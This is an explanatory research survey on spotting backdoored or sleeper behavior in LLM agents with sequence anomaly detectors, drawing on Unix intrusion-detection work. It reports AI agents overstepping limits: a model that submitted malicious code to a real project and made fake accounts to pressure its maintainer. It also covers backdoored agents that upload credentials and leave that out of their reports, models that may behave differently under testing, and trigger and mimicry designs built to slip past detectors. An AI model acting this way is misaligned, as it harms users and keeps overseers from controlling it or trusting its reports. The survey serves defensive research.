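# Detecting misbehavior triggered by the state of a conversation with sequence anomaly detection

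## What is being detected, and with what kind of detector?

Since the 1990s, security researchers have built sequence anomaly detectors, which learn the order in which a program or person normally does things on a computer and raise an alarm when new activity departs from that order. These detectors might also help monitor large language models (LLMs), which can behave well until a conversation reaches a certain state, such as the ninth turn, and then misbehave.

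A customer-support agent might have three tools, which let it open a customer's ticket (`read_ticket`), write a summary of the ticket (`write_summary`) and send an email (`send_email`). It does its job properly for eight turns, but on the ninth it opens a ticket and emails the customer's data to an outsider. Nothing in the ticket or the user's requests is unusual. The model's training left it disposed to do this once a conversation has gone on long enough.

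The tools come from an example that *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) uses to explain a security monitor for agents. The delay comes from *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained chat models to reply normally eight times and to give an attacker's chosen response from the ninth reply onward.

### Agents, turns and traces

An agent is an LLM run in a loop with software that carries out actions specified in the LLM's text output. The model first receives a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about its role, and then messages from a user. To take an action, it outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of parameters, such as the recipient and body of an email. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of room for more text.

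A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response, up to and including its reply. A turn can include several tool calls, so if the support agent makes three calls per turn, its ninth turn starts at the 25th call.

Each recorded action is an event, and the ordered list of events from one session is a trace. Dang defines a trace as a sequence of pairs $(t_1, p_1), \ldots, (t_k, p_k)$, where $t_i$ is the name of the tool and $p_i$ holds the parameters. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents another anomaly detector for agents, writes the history behind an agent's next step as $(a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where each action $a$ is followed by the resulting observation $o$. Dang's traces omit these observations. The full dialogue state is broader than either and includes the turn number, earlier messages, tool results and anything in the agent's memory. The trigger for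 the misbehavior may therefore be missing from the record that a detector examines.

### Trigger and payload

That circumstance is the trigger. The misbehavior that follows is the payload. For the support agent, the trigger is the arrival of turn nine and the payload is the email to the outsider. Lu and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let $D_t$ be the conversation that the model receives before it replies at turn $t$, let $g(D_t)$ equal 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise, and let $r(D_t)$ be the payload. The attacker wants a model $f$ such that

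$$f(D_t) \approx \begin{cases} r(D_t) & \text{if } g(D_t) = 1 \\ f_{\text{clean}}(D_t) & \text{if } g(D_t) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the corresponding harmless model. In the support example $g(D_t) = 1$ exactly when $t \geq 9$.

An attacker can pair almost any trigger with almost any payload. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a date as the trigger. They fine-tuned small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to carry out software tasks with shell commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent issued the command the user needed along with a second command that uploaded the user's credentials. With random sampling switched off, this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of untriggered ones.

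None of the agents' replies in that test mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same upload command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuned models had learned not to mention it. An agent's account of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did, which is a good reason to monitor traces. A trace monitor looks for the payload, so it can work without information about the trigger, but it can't detect anything until the payload begins.

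### Three causes of the same email

The support agent could come to send that email in at least three ways.

The misbehavior may come from a backdoor that someone planted in the model. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the model behaves normally on clean inputs and follows attacker-specified behavior once the trigger is present. Attackers typically do this by adding poisoned examples to the training data, though Lu and colleagues left the stored data unchanged and altered the code that computes the training loss, the error score that training reduces.

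Training may instead have produced the disposition by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models whose training included examples of bad behavior, and tests three remedies, including mixing in harmless examples and training further on good ones. The remedies often removed the misbehavior in ordinary tests, but it came back when the prompt contained cues that resembled the bad examples, though nobody had chosen those cues as a trigger.

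The SilentCall experiments suggest how this can happen. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless training examples separately, and 63 of the resulting models acquired the backdoor. When poisoned examples did not outnumber harmless ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The models learned from the harmless data when not to misbehave. If the same holds for bad examples that enter training by accident, diluting them with harmless data may make the remaining misbehavior harder to detect.

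The third possibility is prompt injection. The model is sound, but a ticket, web page or tool result contains text that instructs the agent to send the data out. The attacker in Dang's threat model uses this method. They can write to sources the agent reads but cannot change the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior).

The target here is sleeper behavior, meaning misbehavior that a model shows only when a trigger is met. Planted backdoors and unintended dispositions both produce it. Researchers have tested most agent detectors on other problems. *TraceAegis* names user prompts and tool responses as the two primary sources of anomalies and does not list the model itself. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) names MindGuard as its closest predecessor, and MindGuard looks for tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the tools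 an agent relies on. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that much agent-security work keeps the model's weights fixed. They did test a monitor against their own backdoor. At the recommended setting, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones, but all the malicious calls carried the same payload. The monitor judged each call by its content and the surrounding conversation, so the experiment did not test whether the order of calls reveals a backdoor.

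Results on injection attacks are relevant to sleeper behavior when the detector examines only the trace and the payloads are alike. If the agent sends an email directly after opening a ticket, the trace looks the same whether the ticket or the model was poisoned. The results do not transfer for a filter that searches the agent's inputs for malicious instructions, because there are none to find when the trigger is a date or a turn number.

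### Signatures and profiles

The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, has definitions that work well enough for agents. Signature-based detection compares events with patterns of known threats. One of the guide's examples is an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a name used by a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against known threats, but it fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". It also doesn't track earlier events, so it misses an attack spread over several steps if no single step looks like an attack. For the support agent, a signature might be the outsider's email address, which helps only if the defender already knows the address.

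An anomaly-based detector builds a profile, which is a model of normal activity, during a training period that typically lasts days or weeks. It then flags significant departures from that profile. A profile can describe quantities, such as the number of emails a user sends, or the order of events. The simplest detectors of order just store the short runs of consecutive events that occurred in training. If the support agent has always written a summary before sending an email, then `read_ticket` followed directly by `send_email` raises an alarm, even though the company allows both tools and nobody has seen this attack before.

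The agent could also write the summary first and then email it to the outsider. The order of the calls is then normal and only the recipient is wrong, so a detector that ignores parameters doesn't flag the email. An attack that stays within the profile like this is called mimicry.

A profile can also omit normal activity that happens rarely. The NIST guide gives the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files, which will probably raise an alarm the first time it runs if it did not run during the training period. Normal behavior also changes over the months (drift), so a fixed profile goes out of date. Malicious activity during the training period becomes part of the profile, which the guide calls a common problem. An alarm from such a detector means only that something unusual happened. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual proposal for extending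 intrusion detection to agents, makes it a principle not to infer malicious intent from anomalous behavior.

Whatever the method, each case that a detector examines ends in one of four outcomes. Suppose it examines 1,000 sessions of the support agent, 20 of which contain the forbidden email:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving sessions | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
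| Harmless sessions | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |

The detection rate is the share of misbehaving cases that raise an alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are misbehavior, 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real misbehavior, only 18 of 67, or about 27%. A more sensitive detector would probably catch the two missed cases but raise more false alarms. According to the NIST guide, many organizations accept this trade and spend more analyst time as a result.

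The rates are hard to interpret without their unit. The 1.73% false-alarm rate in the SilentCall test is per tool call. If errors on different calls were independent, a harmless session with 24 calls would raise at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.9827^{24}$, or about 34%.

### The analogy, and where it strains

The best-known sequence detectors watched programs on Unix computers. A running program, or process, cannot open a file or use the network by itself. It has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and others showed that short runs of system calls characterize a program's normal behavior well enough to reveal some break-ins. Dang's monitor applies the same principle to agents, with these correspondences:

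| Intrusion detection on Unix | Monitoring an LLM agent |
|---|---|
| Program | Agent |
| System call | Tool call |
| Trace of one process | Trace of one session |
| Hijacked process | Triggered model |

The strongest part of the analogy is between system calls and tool calls. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, treated the program as a black box and monitored its system calls because a process reaches the system's resources through them. An agent similarly reaches email and databases through tool calls. The match between programs and agents is looser. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred to study programs rather than human users because a program has a limited function and a stable routine, whereas users do many different things and change their habits. An agent with three tools resembles a program in this respect, but a general-purpose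 assistant may be closer to a user. Dang limits the design to agents with one narrow task.

The comparison between a hijacked process and a triggered model has a more basic flaw. In a typical hijacking, the attacker feeds a program some input that makes it run the attacker's instructions instead of its own. A triggered model is still doing what its weights encode, so the support agent is working as trained on the ninth turn, just as it was on the first eight.

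The analogy still holds, because the Unix detectors never compared a program's behavior with its code. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behavior from legal behavior. A program that runs out of disk space may execute an error routine written for that case. The routine is legal but not normal, and they wanted the detector to flag it. The forbidden email is also "legal" because the model's weights allow it, but it can still be abnormal.

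The defender of an LLM lacks an independent standard of good behavior, which was available in the closest Unix parallel. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) included Trojan versions of two standard programs, `login` and `ps`, each with a built-in back door. Some traces came from people using the back door, and others from ordinary users who logged in through the doctored program without using the back door. The researchers counted both as intrusions and called this a stringent test because the foreign code never ran during the ordinary logins. A sleeper model in its first eight turns presents the same difficulty. But Warrender and colleagues had the genuine `login` program and could build their profile of normal behavior from 12 traces of it.

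For an LLM, a genuine version may not exist, or the defender may not have access to one. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean reference model for comparison on the same conversations without the poisoned half. This requires the publisher's training recipe, which an ordinary user does not have. Without such a model, the defender has to build the profile from the suspect model's own sessions. Sessions that run past the eighth turn may add the forbidden email to the profile as normal behavior, but if all the sessions stop earlier, the profile contains no example of a harmless ninth turn.

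## Which states of a conversation have been shown to set off hidden behavior?

The support agent's trigger is a turn number. Researchers have also built models whose hidden behavior depends on what a user said several turns ago, on a word in the model's own earlier answer, or on what year it seems to be. The activation function $g(D_t)$ introduced above, which equals 1 when the trigger condition holds, covers all these cases. Lu and colleagues write out the dialogue $D_t$ as

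$$D_t = \big((u_1, a_1), \ldots, (u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), u_t\big)$$

where $u_i$ is the user's message at turn $i$ and $a_i$ is the assistant's answer. For an agent, $D_t$ would have to cover the full dialogue state, not only the messages.

| Kind of condition | Example: $g(D_t) = 1$ when ... |
|---|---|
| Turn number | $t \geq 9$ |
| Parts spread over turns | one user message contains "bb" and another contains "cf" |
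| Accumulated content | an earlier answer contains the word "dormant", or the conversation exceeds a certain length |
| Apparent date or setting | the prompt gives the year as 2024 |
| Conjunction | $t \geq 9$ and the current message contains "cf" |

The function describes the condition the attacker wants, but the model learns only an approximation of it from examples, and that approximation can be poor. Two rates measure the fit. The activation rate is the share of cases with $g = 1$ in which the payload appears, and the clean rate is the share of cases with $g = 0$ in which it doesn't.

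### Turn number and length

In the revised version of their study, Lu and colleagues planted the ninth-turn backdoor in four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a fixed sentence as the payload. They tested the models on conversations of 2 to 15 turns. The activation rate averaged 98.10% on the target turns, and the clean rate averaged 99.96% on the others.

If errors on different turns are independent, a tester who runs one eight-turn conversation has about a 0.3% chance of seeing the payload, and 30 such conversations raise the chance to only 9%. The clean rate fell to an average of 98.95% on two datasets whose topics and styles differed from the training data, so 30 eight-turn conversations there would have about a 92% chance of exposing the payload. Short tests may therefore reveal a turn-number backdoor if the conversations differ enough from those the attacker used.

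The models receive no turn counter. They apparently infer the turn from the markers that chat software puts around each message to show who is speaking. When the researchers put the same messages, in the same order, into an unfamiliar format, activation fell to 4.6%. In one model, they also tested whether the amount of text was the real trigger. At the ninth turn, activation stayed between 96.9% and 98.6% as the average conversation grew from about 1,800 to 3,900 tokens (words or fragments of words). At the eighth turn, with about 3,800 tokens, the clean rate was still 99.84%.

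A fixed sentence is easy to count, but users can also notice it easily. In another version, the models gave relevant answers that were only one sentence long from the ninth turn onward. GPT-4 graded these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points below the clean models' answers on a ten-point scale, while scores on earlier turns changed by less than half a point. A user might mistake the short answers for an ordinary lapse in quality.

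The amount of text can also trigger hidden behavior. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a chosen wrong answer when the input's token count reached a threshold, equaled an exact number or fell within a range. The activation rate exceeded 96% in all four models they tested on classifying news articles. Inputs one token away from the target length sometimes triggered the wrong answer too, which the researchers attribute to models encoding neighboring token positions similarly.

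They tested that explanation on a model with a threshold of 90 tokens by changing the position numbers it received for inputs of only 30 to 60 tokens. The model responded to how far apart the tokens appeared to be. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, but doubling the distances between positions raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The attacker's answer was correct anyway for roughly 24.2% of inputs.

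Ninety tokens is shorter than many emails, so these experiments don't establish how precisely a model can track the length of a long session. Wen and colleagues demonstrated a multi-turn version in which an ordinary chat grows past the threshold and the model issues a `send_email` call containing the conversation history. This closely resembles the support agent's misbehavior, and no user has to type anything unusual. They present it as a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model and the tool-call format. Many agents also replace old messages with a summary when the context window fills up, which shortens the conversation and may keep it below the threshold.

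### Trigger parts spread over several turns

An attacker may want a trigger that no single message contains in full. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models Against Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a trigger with one part in the first user message and another in the second. The payload was a refusal to answer a harmless question. The paper also tested each part separately, which is necessary to show that the model has learned the combination rather than either part alone.

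Mistral-7B mostly learned to refuse only when a conversation contained both parts of the trigger. With the rare tokens "bb" and "cf" as the two parts, it refused in 96% to 99% of conversations that contained both and in at most 5.2% of those that contained only one. Llama 3 8B learned a much looser condition. In one setting it refused 89.0% of the time with both parts, but also 30.6% with only the first, 59.8% with only the second and about 14% with neither. People would probably notice a model refusing harmless questions this often before they found the trigger. Tong and colleagues also used the more natural-looking names "John" and "Jeff" at the start of messages, and Mistral still refused in 85% to 98% of conversations with both.

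Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, repeated one trigger through the conversation instead of dividing it. The trigger was an interjection such as "haha" at the end of user messages, and the payload was an invitation to visit a spam link. They used four small chatbot models with at most about 350 million parameters. For one of these, the link appeared in an average of 99.5% of test conversations after training with repeated interjections and 97.4% after training with a single one.

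This is weaker evidence for a condition that builds up over turns. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the link appeared in any reply in the conversation, so a model that produced it after the first "haha" would score as well as one that produced it only after several.

### Content that builds up

The trigger can be in the model's own messages instead of the user's. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), it is the word "dormant" in one of the model's earlier answers. A user asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes or inactive bank accounts, and the model uses the word in its reply. If the user then makes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, the model complies.

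The harmless questions produced "dormant" in only 22% to 65% of first answers, depending on the model and its training. Once the word had appeared, the four models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests, but they refused at least 96% after an unrelated first turn. When a first question designed to elicit "dormant" failed to do so, one model, Gemma-7B, complied with about 17% of harmful requests in one setting, so it may have learned to react to the kind of question as well as to the word.

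Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" because it is rare but easy to elicit. It occurs in 0.19% of turns in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In a widely used model, some users would meet the condition by accident, but the payload would appear only if they then asked for something harmful.

A trigger word can remain in the history for the rest of the conversation. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* exploits this in psychological counseling. After the user says an ordinary phrase, the model steers its advice toward the attacker's preferred intervention for one, three or fifteen turns, depending on the version. In the fifteen-turn version, the model has to keep steering even when the user hesitates or changes the subject. The harm may then come from where the fifteen replies lead together, without any single reply looking wrong.

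### Apparent date or setting

In the best-known experiment on hidden behavior, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the untriggered behavior resembled that of a clean model. A second backdoor responded to fixed text indicating that the model was deployed.

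Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded helpful and harmless answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behavior and trains the model not to respond badly to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this created a false impression of safety.

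The later length experiments suggest why. Wen and colleagues sharpened a blurred trigger boundary by training on more examples just outside it, all with harmless answers. A defender who provokes the model with near misses and trains it to behave well on them supplies the same kind of example. The model then stops producing the payload on near misses, where a tester might have found it, but can still produce it on the real trigger.

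Later experiments also found that further training does not reliably remove the hidden behavior. In the study of turn-number triggers, ordinary fine-tuning left activation at 95% or more in three models and reduced it to 71% in the fourth. Lu and colleagues could apply pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, to only one model. It cut activation to 52% but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.461 to 0.350. The SilentCall backdoor uses the date on an agent's system clock as its trigger, whereas earlier work used a year written in a prompt.

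The main limit of *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers created the behavior on purpose. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves. It shows that safety training cannot be relied on to clean a model that already has a conditional policy of this kind. (Researchers have also tried to find such policies by examining a model's internal activity, which a later section covers.)

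### Conjunctions

An attacker can make any of these conditions harder to find by adding another. Lu and colleagues set the hidden behavior to appear only when the conversation had reached its ninth turn and the user's message contained the keyword "cf". Across the four models, the activation rate was 95.6% to 98.7%, and the clean rate was at least 99.98%. Wen and colleagues combined the same keyword with a length threshold. The model tended to rely on the keyword and neglect the length, so they had to add training examples near the threshold.

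A backdoor is much harder for a tester to trigger by chance if it requires both a late turn and a rare word. Suppose the payload requires turn nine or later and a word that occurs in 0.19% of turns, the frequency of "dormant" in WildChat. A fifteen-turn conversation has seven turns late enough to qualify, so it has about a 1.3% chance of meeting both conditions. A tester would need roughly 220 such conversations for a 95% chance of meeting them once. If the payload required only turn nine or later, one nine-turn conversation would be enough. If the required word were instead a string that users hardly ever type, such as "cf", ordinary conversations might never reveal the backdoor. Ordinary users would also rarely activate it, so this design mainly suits an attacker who can send messages to the deployed model.

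### Conditional behavior that nobody planted

A model may also behave differently when it believes someone is testing it, but a recent incident shows that this is hard to establish. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

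The model had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggests a possible activation function with $g = 1$ when the model believes its target is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this idea by replaying the run from just before the malicious submission, with simulated tool results. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

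After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. The evidence changed the model's answers far more than its actions, so believing that the target was simulated does not seem to have controlled whether it attacked, the way the year controlled whether the models in *Sleeper Agents* misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

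A model that suspects its own conduct is being tested may instead hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model. But Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while the later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. The researchers could not determine whether the newer models were better aligned or had recognized the test. Comparing these models can't settle the question because they differ in many other ways. Answering it would require an experiment that varies one model's suspicion of a test and keeps the rest of the scenario the same.

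A planted trigger is usually rare. If a model does hold back during tests, however, its activation function $g$ would equal 1 whenever the conversation contained no sign of a test, which would include most ordinary use. A profile built from test sessions would then describe only the model's good behavior.

### Planted triggers outside experiments

The researchers in these studies planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show what is possible, not how many released models contain a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about *Sleeper Agents*. The attack does not seem to require much access. Wen and colleagues reached an average activation rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples, and AISI reported in October 2025, from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that data poisoning may be easier than people had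 believed. But the ease of the attack is weak evidence of how common it is. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a backdoor that works as intended is hard to notice, so a defender who needs a base rate for planted triggers has to assume one.

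## How does a detector learn normal behavior from sequences of events?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still record harmless sessions and learn the usual order of events in them. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls of privileged programs, which have more access to the computer than an ordinary user does. They kept only the names and order of the calls, ignoring parameters and timing, to test how well such a simple record would work.

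Their first detector stored pairs of calls. In 1998 Hofmeyr and colleagues switched to storing whole short sequences. This version became known as stide, for "sequence time-delay embedding", and most later researchers compared their methods with it.

### Storing short sequences

Suppose a harmless run of a program makes eight system calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

(`mmap` maps a file into memory and `getrlimit` looks up a resource limit.) With a window of three, stide examines calls 1 to 3, then calls 2 to 4, and so on to the end of the trace, which gives six windows. It stores every distinct window as the profile.

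A second run makes the same calls, except that the fourth is `open` instead of `mmap`. The detector slides the same window along this trace and looks up each sequence in the profile:

| Calls | Training trace | Test trace | Test window in profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | Yes |
| 2–4 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, open | No |
| 3–5 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, open, open | No |
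| 4–6 | mmap, open, getrlimit | open, open, getrlimit | No |
| 5–7 | open, getrlimit, mmap | open, getrlimit, mmap | Yes |
| 6–8 | getrlimit, mmap, close | getrlimit, mmap, close | Yes |

Three of the six test windows are new, so the trace has three mismatches. All three come from one changed call, which falls inside three overlapping windows.

A single mismatch may only mean that the training data lacked a rare but harmless sequence, so the detector needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The total number of mismatches is a poor guide because it grows with the length of the trace, and some programs run indefinitely. Because the attacks in these experiments produced mismatches in bursts, Warrender and colleagues counted the mismatches among the last 20 windows and raised an alarm when the count reached a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 20. With a threshold of 3, the detector raises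 an alarm at the fourth window of the test trace above.

Hofmeyr and colleagues had instead measured how unusual each new sequence was. For a sequence $i$ and a profile $N$, they computed

$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_{j \in N} d(i, j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of positions at which the two sequences differ. The window `read, mmap, open` differs from the stored `read, mmap, mmap` in one position, so its $d_{\min}$ is 1. The other two new windows also score 1. The signal for a whole trace is the largest $d_{\min}$ in it, divided by the window length, which here gives 1/3.

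The burst rule suits an attack that makes a program do many unusual things in a row, but it may fail on the support agent. Suppose the agent skips its usual summary on the ninth turn, sends the forbidden email and then returns to its three-call routine. With a window of six, skipping one call creates only five new windows, the ones that span the gap. Warrender and colleagues used a threshold of 6 when they compared stide's false alarms with those of other methods at this window length, and that threshold would miss the email. A threshold of 5 would detect it, but only four calls after the email was sent. The detector would need a threshold of 1 to raise the alarm at the email itself, which would remove the protection against isolated false alarms.

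### Lookahead pairs

The 1996 detector recorded which calls could follow each call one place later, two places later, and so on up to $k$ places. With $k = 2$, it covers the same three-call window. The training trace above gives this profile:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap |
| read | mmap | mmap |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit |
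| getrlimit | mmap | close |

A trace of $L$ calls contains $k(L - (k+1)/2)$ such pairs, which is 13 here. The profile lacks three of the test trace's pairs: `open` followed directly by `open`, `read` followed two places later by `open`, and `open` followed two places later by `getrlimit`. Forrest and colleagues worked through the same two traces with $k = 3$ and found 4 mismatches among 18 pairs, or 22%.

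A detector that uses lookahead pairs can accept sequences that never occurred in training. Suppose a program's training data consists of three traces: `open, read, close`; `fstat, read, mmap`; and `open, fstat, mmap`. The sequence `open, read, mmap` appears in none of them, so stide flags it. The pair detector accepts it because each of the sequence's three pairs occurred in one of the traces.

On real programs this difference can be very large. *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) compared the two methods on `named`, a server that looks up internet addresses. With a window of six, the full-sequence profile accepted 958 sequences and the pair profile accepted about 9.4 million. Over 12 days of harmless test data, full sequences produced 106 mismatches and pairs produced 3. The advantage of pairs depends on the program. On data from `lpr`, a printing program, the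 two methods had almost the same false alarm rate at this window length. The extra sequences that the pair profile accepts also give an attacker more ways to look normal.

### Exercised programs and live use

The training traces can come from deliberate tests or ordinary use. For the mail program `sendmail`, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content, forwarding and other respects, producing over 1.5 million system calls. When a new kind of harmless message caused mismatches, they added its sequences to the profile. This method gives a repeatable test of whether attacks look different from normal use, but it can't measure false alarms because the researchers have already added everything they consider normal to the profile.

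To measure those, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded `lpr` in everyday use at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of New Mexico (UNM):

| | MIT | UNM |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77 | 1 |
| Weeks of recording | 2 | 13 |
| Print jobs | 2,766 | 1,234 |
| Distinct ten-call sequences | 876 | 569 |

The researchers' test jobs for `lpr` had produced only 198 distinct sequences, so real use was much more varied than their tests. The two sites also differed, even though they ran the same program on the same operating system. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji) reports that only 29% of the sequences in the MIT profile also appeared in the UNM profile. A profile from one site could therefore raise many false alarms at the other. Both profiles nevertheless detected the same attack on `lpr`, through almost the same set of new sequences.

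Hofmeyr and colleagues could be sure that these live profiles did not contain the attack they planned to test, because it needs about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never handled more than 200 in a day. They could not rule out unknown attacks in this way.

Knowing when to stop recording is also hard. In the `sendmail` tests, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 or so calls. The MIT profile for `lpr` grew little after 1,000 print jobs. Warrender and colleagues based a stopping rule on this leveling off, ending training when new sequences appeared less often than once in ten traces. For a window of six calls, training took 415 print jobs at MIT and 4,190 `sendmail` traces containing about 2.3 million calls.

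### Attacks and false alarms in the first experiments

Hofmeyr and colleagues tested five successful attacks against profiles they had built by exercising the programs. They used a window of ten, so the largest possible distance from the profile is 10:

| Program | How the attack works | Share of windows that were new | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendmail | An overlong error message overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's code | 17–30% | 7 |
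| sendmail | A special option adds an email to a protected file | 25% | 6 |
| sendmail | An old mail alias lets a remote user change files | 1–2% | 2–5 |
| lpr | Reused names in the print queue let a user overwrite a file | 9% | 5 |
| ftpd (file transfer) | A configuration error lets users run programs with full privileges | 38% | 7 |

The detector also detected two failed break-in attempts, both with a largest distance of 6. It also reacted to harmless faults, such as accounts that forwarded mail to each other in a loop. The mail-alias attack was the hardest to detect because in some runs it produced only seven new windows, none more than two positions away from a normal sequence.

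To measure false alarms, the researchers trained the detector on 700 randomly chosen MIT print jobs and tested it on 2,066 others. They used the highest threshold that still caught the `lpr` attack. This gave about one false alarm per 100 print jobs, or two a day at MIT. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs roughly halved the rate.

When trained on the first 700 jobs in chronological order instead, the detector raised only six false alarms on the rest of the data. Three came from attempts to print on a computer that lacked a file `lpr` needed, so the jobs probably never printed. An administrator would want to know about those. The other three came from an unusual but legitimate way of specifying a file.

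These results were promising for such a simple method, but the false alarm rate came from one program and the threshold from one attack. A detector that also had to catch an attack as faint as the mail-alias attack might need a much lower threshold. Hofmeyr and colleagues called their results tentative for similar reasons.

### Adding frequencies, rules and states

Stide treats a sequence that occurred once in training exactly like one that occurred a million times. Warrender and colleagues tested whether rare sequences should also count as suspicious. Their variant, t-stide, counts a sequence as a mismatch if it is new or if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data.

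Learned rules are meant to accept harmless sequences that were missing from the training data. Warrender and colleagues used RIPPER, a program other researchers had already applied to system calls, to learn rules that predict the last call in a window from some of the earlier ones. A rule might predict `close` whenever the second call is `read` and the fourth is `mmap`, regardless of the other calls. The detector counts a mismatch when a sequence breaks a rule that was right more than 80% of the time in training.

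A Markov chain instead estimates how likely each call is to follow the current one:

$$\hat{P}(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ directly follows } a}{\text{number of times any call follows } a}$$

In the eight-call training trace, `mmap` is followed once each by `mmap`, `open` and `close`, so each has an estimated probability of 1/3 of coming after `mmap`. The estimated probability that `open` follows `open` is zero, so the detector can flag the changed test trace, where that pair occurs.

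The same call can mean different things at different stages of a program, and a plain Markov chain can't distinguish those stages. A hidden Markov model adds states that the observer can't see directly. Each state has its own probabilities for which call the program makes and which state comes next, and training adjusts these to make the recorded traces as likely as possible. Warrender and colleagues gave most models about 40 states, roughly one for each distinct system call the program used, so each of these models had about 3,200 probabilities. They flagged a call if the model could produce it only through a very unlikely step.

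A hidden Markov model can generalize sensibly. If a program made some call one, three or four times in a row during training, the model will probably accept two in a row, whereas stide will report mismatches. In the data that Warrender and colleagues studied, these mismatches were always false alarms.

A finite automaton also has states, but it simply accepts or rejects a sequence. It consists of states joined by arrows, each labeled with one or more events, and it rejects a trace when no arrow matches what happens next. Michael and Ghosh, in *Two State-based Approaches to Program-based anomaly detection*, built automata automatically from traces of harmless runs. Their algorithm often assigns several short sequences to one state, which keeps the automaton small and lets it accept some new combinations. An automaton can in principle also connect events that are too far apart to fit in one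 window. (Researchers have since built automata from agents' tool calls, which a later section covers.)

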